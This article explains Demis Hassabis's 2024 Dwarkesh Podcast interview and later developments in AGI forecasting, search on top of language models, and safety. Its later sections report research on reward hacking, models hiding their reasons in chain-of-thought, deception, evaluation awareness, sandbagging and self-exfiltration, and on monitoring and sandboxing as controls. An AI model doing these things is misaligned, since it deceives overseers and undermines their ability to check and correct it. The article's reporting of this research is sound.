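# Demis Hassabis on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2024: AGI, search on top of language models, and risk

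## Who was speaking in February 2024, and from what position?

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in 2010. He was still running it, under the name Google DeepMind, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in early 2024. The Dwarkesh Podcast released the interview, *Demis Hassabis* (2024), on 28 February. It lasts just over an hour, starting with the nature of intelligence and then covering reinforcement learning, scaling, the training of Google's Gemini models, governance, the security of models against theft, and robotics. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. The original title ended with "Rogue Nations Threat", but Patel's version with the full transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, now has "AlphaFold"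 instead, the name of DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures.

### Hassabis and his laboratory

Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who programmed the video game Theme Park at 17, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS*. After a computer science degree at Cambridge, he founded a games company, Elixir Studios, and ran it from 1998 to 2005. He then spent four years on a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London and a year as a postdoctoral fellow, according to the dates in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*. His research linked memory with imagination. He told Patel that the brain rebuilds a past event from familiar components rather than replaying it like a videotape, and that it imagines by combining the same components in a new way, for instance to plan. He thought the AI systems of 2024 probably still lacked this ability.

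DeepMind started in London and made its name with deep reinforcement learning, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Dr Demis Hassabis FREng*. Hassabis told Patel that the founders bet on learning and generality because they had watched the expert systems of the 1990s fail. Those systems ran on masses of hand-written rules that turned out to be wrong or too rigid. Google bought the company in 2014. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said he knew at the time that he was in some ways underselling, and chose Google mostly for its enormous computing power.

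Computing power was also a reason for the merger that gave Hassabis his position in 2024. Google had a second AI laboratory, Google Brain, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the merger was meant to speed up work, improve collaboration and simplify decisions. Ten months later he told Patel that Gemini, whose name alludes to twins, was the "first fruit" of the merger, and he listed pooled computing resources among the gains. He told Fortune more bluntly in 2026 that even Google did not have enough computing power for two projects at the frontier.

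Hassabis was CEO of Google DeepMind when he spoke to Patel, but he no longer holds that post. On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while continuing to lead the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its operations. Hassabis said he wanted time for the big picture as AGI approached. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) described a difficult period for the company, with its next flagship model months late and several senior researchers lost to competitors. Nolan also noted that Hassabis had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, which was awarded after the interview.

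### The terms he used

A large language model (LLM), such as Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-4, is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "Paris" a high one. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it, for example by retraining it to answer questions that its developer had trained it to refuse.

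Training sets the model's weights. A computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across a vast body of text. This lowers the average training loss, which measures how far off the predictions are. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1 and about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9.

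In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. A chess program might get one point for a win and nothing for a loss, and after many games it favours the moves that tended to lead to wins. Chatbot developers use a variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward.

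Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A chatbot rewarded for people's approval may become misaligned by learning to flatter them when they want the truth. Patel raised a harder case with Hassabis. If a system smarter than its overseers submits a change to a million-line program, who could read the change closely enough to tell whether it does what they wanted?

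### Scaling as an open question

Scaling means improving a model by training it with more computing power ("compute"), more data and more parameters. The strong version of the scaling hypothesis holds that enough compute and a wide enough range of data will produce intelligence. Patel asked which parts of it were right and wrong. Hassabis did not take a side, calling it "kind of an empirical question". He said that some people expected scaling to level off or hit a brick wall and others did not, but nobody knew, so the thing to do was to push it as hard as possible and see.

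Hassabis said he was surprised by how well large models already worked, calling them "almost unreasonably effective for what they are". Five years earlier, he would have guessed that machines needed another algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps one closer to how the brain works, before they could form concepts and abstractions, but LLMs seemed to learn these implicitly. They also had some grounding, meaning a connection between words and what they refer to, although until recently they had learned only from text. He guessed that human raters, who live in the real world, may pass some of this grounding to the models through their feedback, and that language may contain more information about the world than linguists had thought. He also saw signs that getting better at coding can improve a model's general reasoning, though he wanted much more evidence. These were a practitioner's impressions,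 and he cited no experiments to support them.

Because of this uncertainty, Hassabis divided the laboratory's effort between scaling and inventing the next architectures and algorithms. His "loose betting" was that AGI would need both. He said "you can think of" the split as about half and half, which is more a loose description than a budget, and the two halves overlap. A new idea is only useful if it still works in a large model, so researchers have to test it at a reasonable size, which takes a great deal of compute. Some ideas fail in small trials and succeed in large ones, and he considered those more valuable. By this reasoning, a laboratory short of compute also falls behind in invention. This favored Google, which he expected to have the most compute "by far" of any research laboratory that year.

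He has kept to this position. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he repeated the even split and the bet. He said the company had never really seen a wall, though there might be diminishing returns, with progress somewhere between exponential growth and a standstill. The title of an April 2026 interview, 20VC's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), includes the words "We Have Not Hit Scaling Laws". Hassabis had a product to defend on both occasions. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training run. That fits a bet on both scale and invention better than it fits the strong hypothesis, although post-training can also use a lot of compute.

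### What training Gemini involved

Patel asked why, if scaling works, Gemini shouldn't be made ten times bigger at once. Hassabis answered that only so much compute fits into one data centre, and spreading a training run over several is a difficult engineering problem. Engineers also have to choose a run's hyperparameters before it begins. These are settings such as how far each correction moves the weights, and values that suit a small model can be wrong for a large one. Researchers estimate the right values by extrapolating from smaller runs, but Hassabis said those extrapolations sometimes fail over several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory needs data points in between to correct its settings. He called this "a bit of an art form" and put the sensible maximum increase between generations at about tenfold. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes three generations, each of which needs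 its settings readjusted.

At least one competitor has since taken a bigger step. Elon Musk's xAI stated that it trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on around 15 times the compute of Grok 2, according to the table *Compute-intensive models*. The limit was therefore not a hard one, but Hassabis had offered it as a rule of thumb, qualified with "probably", and 15 is not far from 10. Grok 3 was also the first model that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). Extrapolating the trend, the group projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

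Patel then asked why it was necessary to go step by step when OpenAI had reported that it could forecast GPT-4's training loss from models trained with thousands of times less compute. Hassabis replied that the loss is often predictable, but the abilities people care about sometimes are not. A lower loss may not lead to a better score in mathematics or on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. One way this can happen is that steady improvement on each step of a problem looks like a sudden leap on the whole problem. If a problem requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves it in about 11% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% it succeeds in 90%.

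Later research mostly supports him. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the laws for training loss as well established but finds little consensus on how to predict performance on actual tasks, called "downstream" performance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, others plateau and a few get worse. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) challenges him most directly. It predicts accuracy from the training budget without using loss as an intermediate step, and gets good results on several popular benchmarks.

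These findings conflict less than they seem to. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also offers a remedy, a small neural network that learns from many models' past accuracy curves and their losses on individual tokens. Its forecasts on 66 tasks were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the standard formula. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, whatever their size, if the mix of training data is the same. Researchers can therefore chart the relation between loss and ability even if it is irregular. Hassabis made much the same point in 2024, when he called it "not a perfectly understood mapping" but said his teams were getting better at it.

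Hassabis commented on the size of Gemini only once, after Patel mentioned a perception that other laboratories got more out of their compute. Hassabis disagreed and said that Gemini 1 had used roughly as much compute as GPT-4 was rumoured to have used, "maybe slightly more", though he did not know exactly what OpenAI had used. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of that generation, used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Compute-intensive models* gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which would make Gemini's run more than twice as large. But Epoch AI marks its Gemini figure as low-precision, and an error of a factor of two would not be surprising. The estimates therefore support his other description, "in the same ballpark", but not a more precise comparison.

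The most important claims in the interview go beyond Gemini. Hassabis thought LLMs were a necessary part of AGI but would probably need planning and search on top, as in DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. He said AGI-like systems within a decade would not surprise him. He also argued that developers needed much better tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and that they had to guard model weights against hostile states. In his view, advocates of open models had yet to explain how to stop misuse, and decisions about the technology needed international agreement.

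## Why did Hassabis want to add search to language models?

Hassabis thought large language models had learned a great deal about the world but had no good way to use that knowledge to plan. When Patel asked about tree search, in which a program explores branching sequences of steps and chooses which branches to examine further, Hassabis called it "a super promising direction". The language model would serve as a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to events and actions. He thought such a model was "necessary, but probably insufficient" for AGI. On top of this model, his teams were working on adding planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's, which might chain lines of reasoning together and search a very large number of possibilities.

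A model trained on thousands of mathematical proofs can suggest a few sensible next steps in a new proof, which saves trying every step the rules allow. But if it writes the proof from start to finish, one bad step near the beginning can spoil the rest. A search program can follow several suggestions for a few steps, compare where they lead, and return to an earlier branch if the current one goes badly. Researchers use the term "prior" for the model's estimate, before any search, of which next steps are promising.

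Patel also asked whether AGI could come from reinforcement learning alone, without starting from a language model. Hassabis saw no theoretical reason why not, and said some of his colleagues were working on it. But he thought that "by far the quickest way" was to start from the knowledge people had already put on the web. AlphaZero is the best evidence for learning from scratch, since it began with random moves and reached superhuman play within a day. But it could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training because a computer can simulate chess perfectly with little computation. Nobody has a simulator like that for running a company or testing a drug, so his preference for starting from existing knowledge seems reasonable.

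### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero's method. Hassabis was one of the co-authors. A neural network takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move, which is the prior, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from that position. The program then runs a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats three steps:

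1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each branch until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves that lead on from it.
3. Backing up: the program works the new value into the running average of every move on the path that led there.

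In training, AlphaZero did this 800 times before each move, then tended to play the moves it had visited most. It played both sides of every game, which is a form of self-play, where copies of a system play or interact with each other and learn from the results.

The finished games then train the network. If *z* is the actual result, *v* the value the network predicted, *p* its move probabilities and π the share of visits that the search gave to each move, training reduces

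(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π ln *p*

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's judgement of positions. The second is the same kind of loss that trains a language model, except that the target is the search's preferred moves rather than the next token. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so copying it improves the network, and the improved network then makes the next search better.

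Selection has to balance moves that look good so far against moves that the program has hardly tried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the score:

*Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value found so far after the move, *P* is the move's prior probability, and *n* is the number of times the search has tried it. *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position, and *c* is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as *n* grows.

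Suppose that *c* is 1 and the program has made 16 tries, divided among three lines of play.

| Line | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.7 | 12 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 |

For B, the bonus is 0.2 × 4 / 4 = 0.20, which brings its score to 0.70. The program explores B next, although the network initially favoured A strongly. If the new position has a poor value of 0.10, B's average falls to 0.40 and its score to about 0.56. A is then ahead again at 0.62, so the program returns to it.

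### Why a better model needs less search

Patel worried about how much computation search would require. He said that even AlphaGo had needed a lot, since it more or less called on an LLM at every position in its search. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, to process board positions. It did not contain an LLM. But his point holds, because AlphaGo had to run a network on each new position it evaluated, and a large language model takes far more computation to run than a Go network.

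Hassabis replied that computing power keeps getting cheaper and that his teams worked on reusing existing data, but his main answer was that a better world model makes search more efficient. A problem with 20 options at each of five steps has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible paths. If the model narrows each step to three options, only 3⁵, or 243, remain. This works only if the model is accurate. If its top three options include the right one 95% of the time at each step, the remaining paths include the right one only about 77% of the time.

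Hassabis illustrated the trade-off with rough figures for a single move. Traditional programs such as Deep Blue and Stockfish might look at millions of possibilities, AlphaGo and AlphaZero at tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. Silver and colleagues counted positions per second: 80,000 for AlphaZero in chess and 16,000 in Go, against 70 million for Stockfish in chess. Their matches allowed one minute per move, enough for 4.8 million positions for AlphaZero in chess and 4.2 billion for Stockfish. Hassabis's figure of tens of thousands is therefore about right for a second of search in chess or a few seconds in Go, but much too low for those matches.

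The comparison still supports his argument. AlphaZero examined almost 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish and won 28 of their 100 games without losing any. Some of that gap exists because a neural network takes much longer to evaluate a position than Stockfish's hand-built formula did. But AlphaZero could not have won with so few positions unless it had chosen and judged them well.

Chess programs know the rules exactly, whereas a language model's picture of the world is learned and imperfect. MuZero is a closer comparison because it learns its own model of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. In Go, it kept improving with longer searches. Across 57 Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping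 at around 100 simulations per move. The paper suggests this may be because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. These results support Hassabis's view that better models and search have to go together.

Hassabis thought people relied even more on good mental models in place of search. He told Patel that brains do not run Monte Carlo tree search, and that someone like Einstein made up for this with extremely accurate mental models of physics. A good enough model could take a thinker most of the way to an original idea, with only "a little bit of search" needed at the end.

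### Rewards and training data outside games

A game has a clear reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. Patel asked whether anything similar could be used to judge if a language model's thought was good. Hassabis agreed that this was one of the challenges of real-world systems, because the goal has to be general yet specific enough to point the system in the right direction. He added that even in science "there are usually ways that you can specify the goal that you're after".

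This answers a narrower question than the one Patel asked. Many ordinary tasks, such as advising a friend or writing a fair reference, have no agreed score. A goal can also be easy to state but slow to check. A laboratory looking for a drug to cure a disease may need years to learn whether it has succeeded, while AlphaZero received a result at the end of every game.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek on training language models to reason, shows how much this matters. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran the code it wrote on a set of tests. The researchers did not use a neural network to judge this work, because they had found that large-scale training could then lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better work. They had no such check for general helpfulness, so they trained a separate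 model to predict which answers people would prefer. They used its scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, again because of reward hacking. Hassabis was right that some valuable problems have clear goals, but he had no solution for the others, and DeepSeek still lacked a good one a year later.

Patel also asked whether self-play could help with a shortage of training data. Hassabis was "very optimistic". He said there was still unused data, especially video, and developers could create more with realistic simulations or by having systems converse with each other. Patel asked how such synthetic data could add anything the model hadn't already learned. Hassabis said this needed "a whole science", which was still at an early stage. He said developers could look for gaps in a model's training data and generate examples to fill them.

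AlphaZero learned something new from its games because the rules of chess determined who had won, regardless of what the network had predicted. Synthetic text has no such independent check unless someone adds one, such as a proof checker, which can be used in mathematics.

### AlphaProof: a language model with a search tree

Five months after the interview, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a system very close to the one Hassabis had described. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. Hassabis had told Patel that his teams were working on AlphaZero-like planning and already had theorem-proving systems, so he was partly describing work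 in progress.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) later described AlphaProof in detail. Its network has 3 billion parameters and first learned to predict tokens in code and mathematical text. The researchers then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Given the state of an unfinished proof, the network suggests next steps and estimates how many remain. A tree search follows the suggestions using a version of the score above, and Lean rejects invalid steps. The system loses one point for each step, which favors short proofs.

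There are far more possible steps in a proof than moves on a chessboard, so the search samples only some of the network's suggestions and takes more from branches that look promising. If a step splits the problem into several parts that all need proof, the search concentrates on the part that seems hardest.

The team needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so they used a version of Gemini to translate about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. Many translations were wrong, but even a wrong translation was a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove, with Lean checking the result. Synthetic data that can be checked this way is a good answer to Patel's question, at least for mathematics.

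AlphaProof also supports the claim that better models need less search. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more. Longer searches also helped, but raising the success rate on those problems from 33.2% to 43.7% took a 360-fold increase in search time, from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips. A further method generates variants of a hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains the network on them before it tries the original again. This raised the success rate to 58.3%, using 500 chip-days per problem.

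At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42, which earned a silver-medal result, one point short of gold. Experts had first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its solutions, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

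This is strong evidence for Hassabis's design, a language model with AlphaZero-style search on top, but only where a perfect checker exists. AlphaProof's network was also specialized in formal proofs and much smaller than the general models he expected an AGI to contain.

### Reasoning learned without a tree

General-purpose models improved at reasoning without explicit tree search, in which a separate program records the branches and decides which to extend. A reasoning model instead writes one long text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In this text it may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, without an outside program tracking the alternatives.

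*DeepSeek-R1* describes how reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer was scored by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. Training made answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 were correct, each correct answer would score about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The researchers gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and explore alternatives. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

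The same team tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but could not make it work well in training. They divided answers into steps and used a second model to estimate the value of each partial answer. Text allows far more continuations than chess allows moves, and when they limited the number of branches, the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a model to judge unfinished arguments reliably, which left the search with poor guidance. They cautioned that their failure did not prove the method unworkable, and suggested that tree search could still complement long reasoning when a finished model answers questions.

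These results support one part of Hassabis's forecast and weaken another. He told Patel that older ideas from reinforcement learning needed to come back and combine with large models, and they did. He had also argued that the starting model mattered, and DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. The method began to work only with larger models. But R1 did not need AlphaZero's tree search. Hassabis had also mentioned chaining lines of reasoning together, which could describe something like R1, though "additional planning search on top" suggests a separate mechanism.

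Google DeepMind also moved away from AlphaProof's design for its next Olympiad result. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a Gemini model with a reasoning mode called Deep Think had reached gold. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, according to Maginative, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported a gold-medal-level result the same month with a general-purpose reasoning model.

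Deep Think is harder to classify than R1. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* mentions new reinforcement learning techniques and training on worked solutions. Neowin describes "parallel thinking", which lets the model explore several solutions at once. This is search in a loose sense, and it fits Hassabis's idea that models should consider alternatives before answering. But a system can write several solutions and combine them without scoring partial solutions or returning to the best branch, and Google DeepMind's public descriptions do not say that Deep Think does either. Its medal is therefore good evidence for spending more computation on each answer, but only weak evidence for using AlphaZero's search method to do it.

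### Solving problems and choosing them

Hassabis told Patel that the systems of 2024 could search large spaces of combinations if someone gave them a clear objective, but could not form the hypothesis themselves or "ask the right question", which he called the hardest part of science.

AI has since gone far beyond school competitions. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984 about number systems in which factorisation into primes is not unique. Mathematicians use an object called the class group to measure how badly unique factorisation fails. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that for one family of these systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, a part of the class group called the 5-torsion subgroup has an average size of exactly 2, as Cohen and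 Lenstra predicted. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding statement for the prime 3 in 1971 but had been unable to extend it to 5.

According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the proof came from Cogentic, a system of several AI agents. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, which ran on an internal version of Gemini 4. Google DeepMind reported that the main theorems had passed a computer check in Lean. This supports Hassabis's view that large models would form the core of such systems but need other components around them. However, the published accounts do not describe a tree search, and a team of agents does not necessarily use one. The proof also does not contradict his remark about questions, because Cohen and Lenstra had posed the question 42 years earlier.

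Hassabis continued to see this gap. The 2025 paper on AlphaProof, which he co-authored, describes going from solving problems to building new theories as particularly challenging, and calls a sense of mathematical taste or beauty an open research question. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, he said that models were still inconsistent, winning Olympiad medals yet making mistakes in much easier mathematics, and that they stopped learning once their developers released them. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he also said that models could plan over short periods but not over years as people do.

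## When did he expect AGI, and what would make it safe to continue?

Hassabis told Patel he "wouldn't be surprised" by AGI-like systems within the next decade (by early 2034). He also said that DeepMind's founders had thought of AGI in 2010 as a 20-year project and that he believed they were on track, which points to about 2030. He gave no specific date or probability, saying there were too many unknowns for "prescribed specific numbers" because human ingenuity keeps producing surprises.

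Patel had prompted Hassabis with a forecast from Shane Legg, a fellow co-founder of DeepMind. Patel recalled 2028 as Legg's mode and thought it might also be his median. The mode is the most likely year, while the median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If a forecaster gives some weight to very late dates, the median falls after the mode, so 2028 could be Legg's most likely year even if he thought AGI would probably come later. Either way, Legg claimed more than Hassabis did, because people are often unsurprised by things they considered only 20% likely. Almost any outcome in 2034 would be consistent with Hassabis's remark.

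### Later forecasts

He later became more specific. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away. A year later, at a World Economic Forum session in Davos, the moderator said he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he stood by that. In April 2026 he told 20VC, in an interview transcribed by Versolexis, that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes the date he gave at Stanford in late May as "2030 plus or minus a year". The newest forecast is from an October 2026 profile in The Wall Street Journal, which Kanchwala summarises in *'It's Soon'*.

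| Date | Forecast | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 20-year project on track; no surprise within a decade | About 2030; by early 2034 |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 (published in June) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
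| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis told the Journal he was "updating nearer and nearer". The middle of his range had indeed moved about a year earlier since the spring of 2026, but the October range lies inside the one he gave in January 2025. If his forecast had not changed at all in those 21 months, "three to five years" would have become roughly one and a quarter to three and a quarter. Hassabis said in April 2026 that his view had not really changed since DeepMind's early days, when Legg extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithms and the founders arrived at about 20 years.

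### What would count as AGI

Whether these forecasts come true depends on how AGI is defined. Hassabis requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind because, he told 20VC, the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. By that standard, a model that could do most office work would still not be AGI if it could not learn on the job. He also wants consistency, which current models lack, so he calls them "jagged intelligences".

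He has proposed an "Einstein test" for the ability he considers hardest, forming a new theory. In 2025 he was already asking Kantrowitz whether a system could invent Go, not just play it, or arrive at relativity with the information Einstein had. In the version Kanchwala describes, developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A Chinese report by 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system must produce the work in Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

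The choice of cutoff matters a great deal because by 1911 Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, a main idea of general relativity that links gravity to acceleration. The earlier cutoff still includes a smaller clue, Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of December 1900, which Einstein used to explain the photoelectric effect. Both versions are also hard to run. Little text survives from before 1911 compared with what modern models train on, so a system might fail only because it had too little data. And a few later sentences left in by mistake could reveal the answer.

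A bigger difficulty with the test is that almost no human would pass it. A system could match a typical person at everything, which is one definition of AGI, and still fail. If AGI instead means matching the best human minds, a system that failed would not qualify, but one that passed might still be unable to learn on the job or plan years ahead. Hassabis's choice of Einstein suggests that he means the best minds, which makes a forecast of 2028 or 2029 much bolder than it would be under most definitions.

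### Would AGI speed up AI research?

Patel asked whether an AGI would accelerate further AI research, over months and years if not overnight. Hassabis called this "potentially possible" and said it partly depended on how society decided to use the first AGI systems. Language models were already good at coding, and DeepMind had theorem provers and AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. He could imagine a combination of these helping to build its successors, though he said people would have to think about the safety implications.

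It is hard to see how society would make that decision. A laboratory that gave up the extra speed would fall behind one that did not. Google was also using AI this way long before it had anything Hassabis would call AGI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed again. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, the main arithmetic in a neural network. According to Google DeepMind, this made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

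Making the operation 23% faster cut its time by about 19%. This saved only 1% of total training time, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of it. Research projects face the same limit. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before, because choosing and running experiments is no quicker.

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said coding and mathematics were easier to automate because their output can be verified, while a prediction about a chemical compound may need a laboratory experiment to test it. He did not know whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without a human. That October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on its most powerful model at the time, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating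 some components with humans still involved.

### His proposals for keeping control

When Patel asked how to align a system smarter than its overseers, Hassabis listed several research directions, starting with evaluations. Developers had no good tests for whether a model could deceive people or copy its own code out of the company's computers. He considered deception a "root node" trait, because if developers could trust a system to show what it really thinks, they could ask it to explain other things about itself. But a model that is good at deception may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Google now looks for this, and its Argon report covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

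He also suggested using narrow AI tools, specialised for one domain, to analyse and summarise what a general system was doing. In Patel's example of a million-line change to a program, such a tool might pick out the few hundred lines that matter, although someone would still have to check that it had picked the right ones. Hardened sandboxes, which are test environments with strong security, would keep the AI in and hackers out, so researchers could experiment more freely. They are useful for studying a system before release, but a system that does useful work eventually has to act outside one.

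Researchers could also look inside the network at the concepts it had formed. Hassabis called this "virtual brain analytics" and compared it to brain scans and recordings from single neurons. He admired the work of Chris Olah, a leading researcher in the field, and encouraged his neuroscientist friends to enter it. Such analysis would make overseers less dependent on a model's behavior and output, but he acknowledged that the techniques of 2024 were limited. They could not, for example, find the part of a network that improves at both language and code.

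Hassabis's last suggestion was that a superhuman system might explain itself, and he compared this to chess. He could not have found the moves that Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen would play, but they could explain a move afterwards and he would understand it. In mathematics, the system might even supply a proof.

In chess, it hardly matters whether the explanation is honest, because a listener can check on the board whether the move is good. But someone trying to find out what a system is aiming for needs its real reasons. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models give them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning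 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time. Multiple-choice questions need little reasoning, so a model can follow a hint without writing about it. A long, complicated plan may be harder to leave out. Still, the chess analogy depends on models being honest about their reasoning, and these models often were not. In April 2026, Hassabis told 20VC that AI systems should not write in a machine language people cannot read. That would keep their reasoning readable, but the reasoning could still be dishonest.

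In April 2025, Google DeepMind turned much of this list into a research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. The plan proposes two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for people to judge alone. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers. The second is to monitor the model and restrict its access, as if it were a potentially untrustworthy employee, to limit the damage if the training has failed. The plan is more systematic than Hassabis's answer, but it leaves many of the research problems open.

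### When he would stop

Patel asked what would make Hassabis comfortable continuing with a model that might set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Hassabis said he would need to understand such systems far better before he could say what conditions they should meet. He wanted researchers to develop the right tests in the few years before such systems arrived. Ideally these would include formal proofs of what a system can do, but he expected those to be hard to obtain and would accept limits established by experiment.

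Patel asked what might make Hassabis stop training Gemini 2. Hassabis gave the example of a system in a sandbox doing something its developers had explicitly told it not to do, then lying about it. In that case, he said, "you would ideally pause" and find out why before continuing. He did not think the systems of 2024 were dangerous, but said that systems might have the potential to be in a few years.

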